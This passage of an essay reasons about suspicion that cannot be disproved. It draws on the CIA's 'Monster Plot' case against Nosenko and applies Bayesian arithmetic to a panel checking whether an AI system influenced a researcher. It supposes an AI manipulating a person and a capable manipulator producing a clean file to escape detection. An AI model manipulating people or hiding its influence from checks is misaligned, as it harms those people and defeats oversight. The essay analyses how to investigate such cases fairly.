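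Nosenko's interrogators had no such stopping point. Heuer and other critics inside the agency objected to a theory that could fit almost any evidence, in which sources who supported Nosenko became suspects too. Colleagues nicknamed it the "Monster Plot", hence the title of the CIA's internal study, *The Monster Plot* (1976). The damage beyond Nosenko himself is harder to establish. A CIA study of the theory's effects reported that there had not been time to examine other operations against the Soviet Union in depth, and that the people it consulted disagreed.

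Suspicion of this kind also involves an error in reasoning. Suppose the panel thinks there is a 10% chance that the system has influenced the researcher. It expects a 20% chance that she will admit to it, and an admission would raise its estimate to 30%. A denial must then lower the estimate to 5%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 10%. If the panel would grow more suspicious whichever answer she gave, it should have been more suspicious before it asked. At most, it can decide that an influenced person would deny it just as often as anyone else, so her denial should leave its estimate unchanged.

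Uninfluenced people usually produce clean files more often than influenced people do, so a clean file shouldn't count as a sign of influence. People who fear very capable manipulators may be tempted to treat it as one, because such a manipulator would try to produce a clean file. The panel could therefore decide before it starts which checks it will make, what result would justify restricting her work, and when the inquiry will end. If the checks find nothing by then, she would return to her job with the same standing as before, and the file would list the checks and record that they found nothing.
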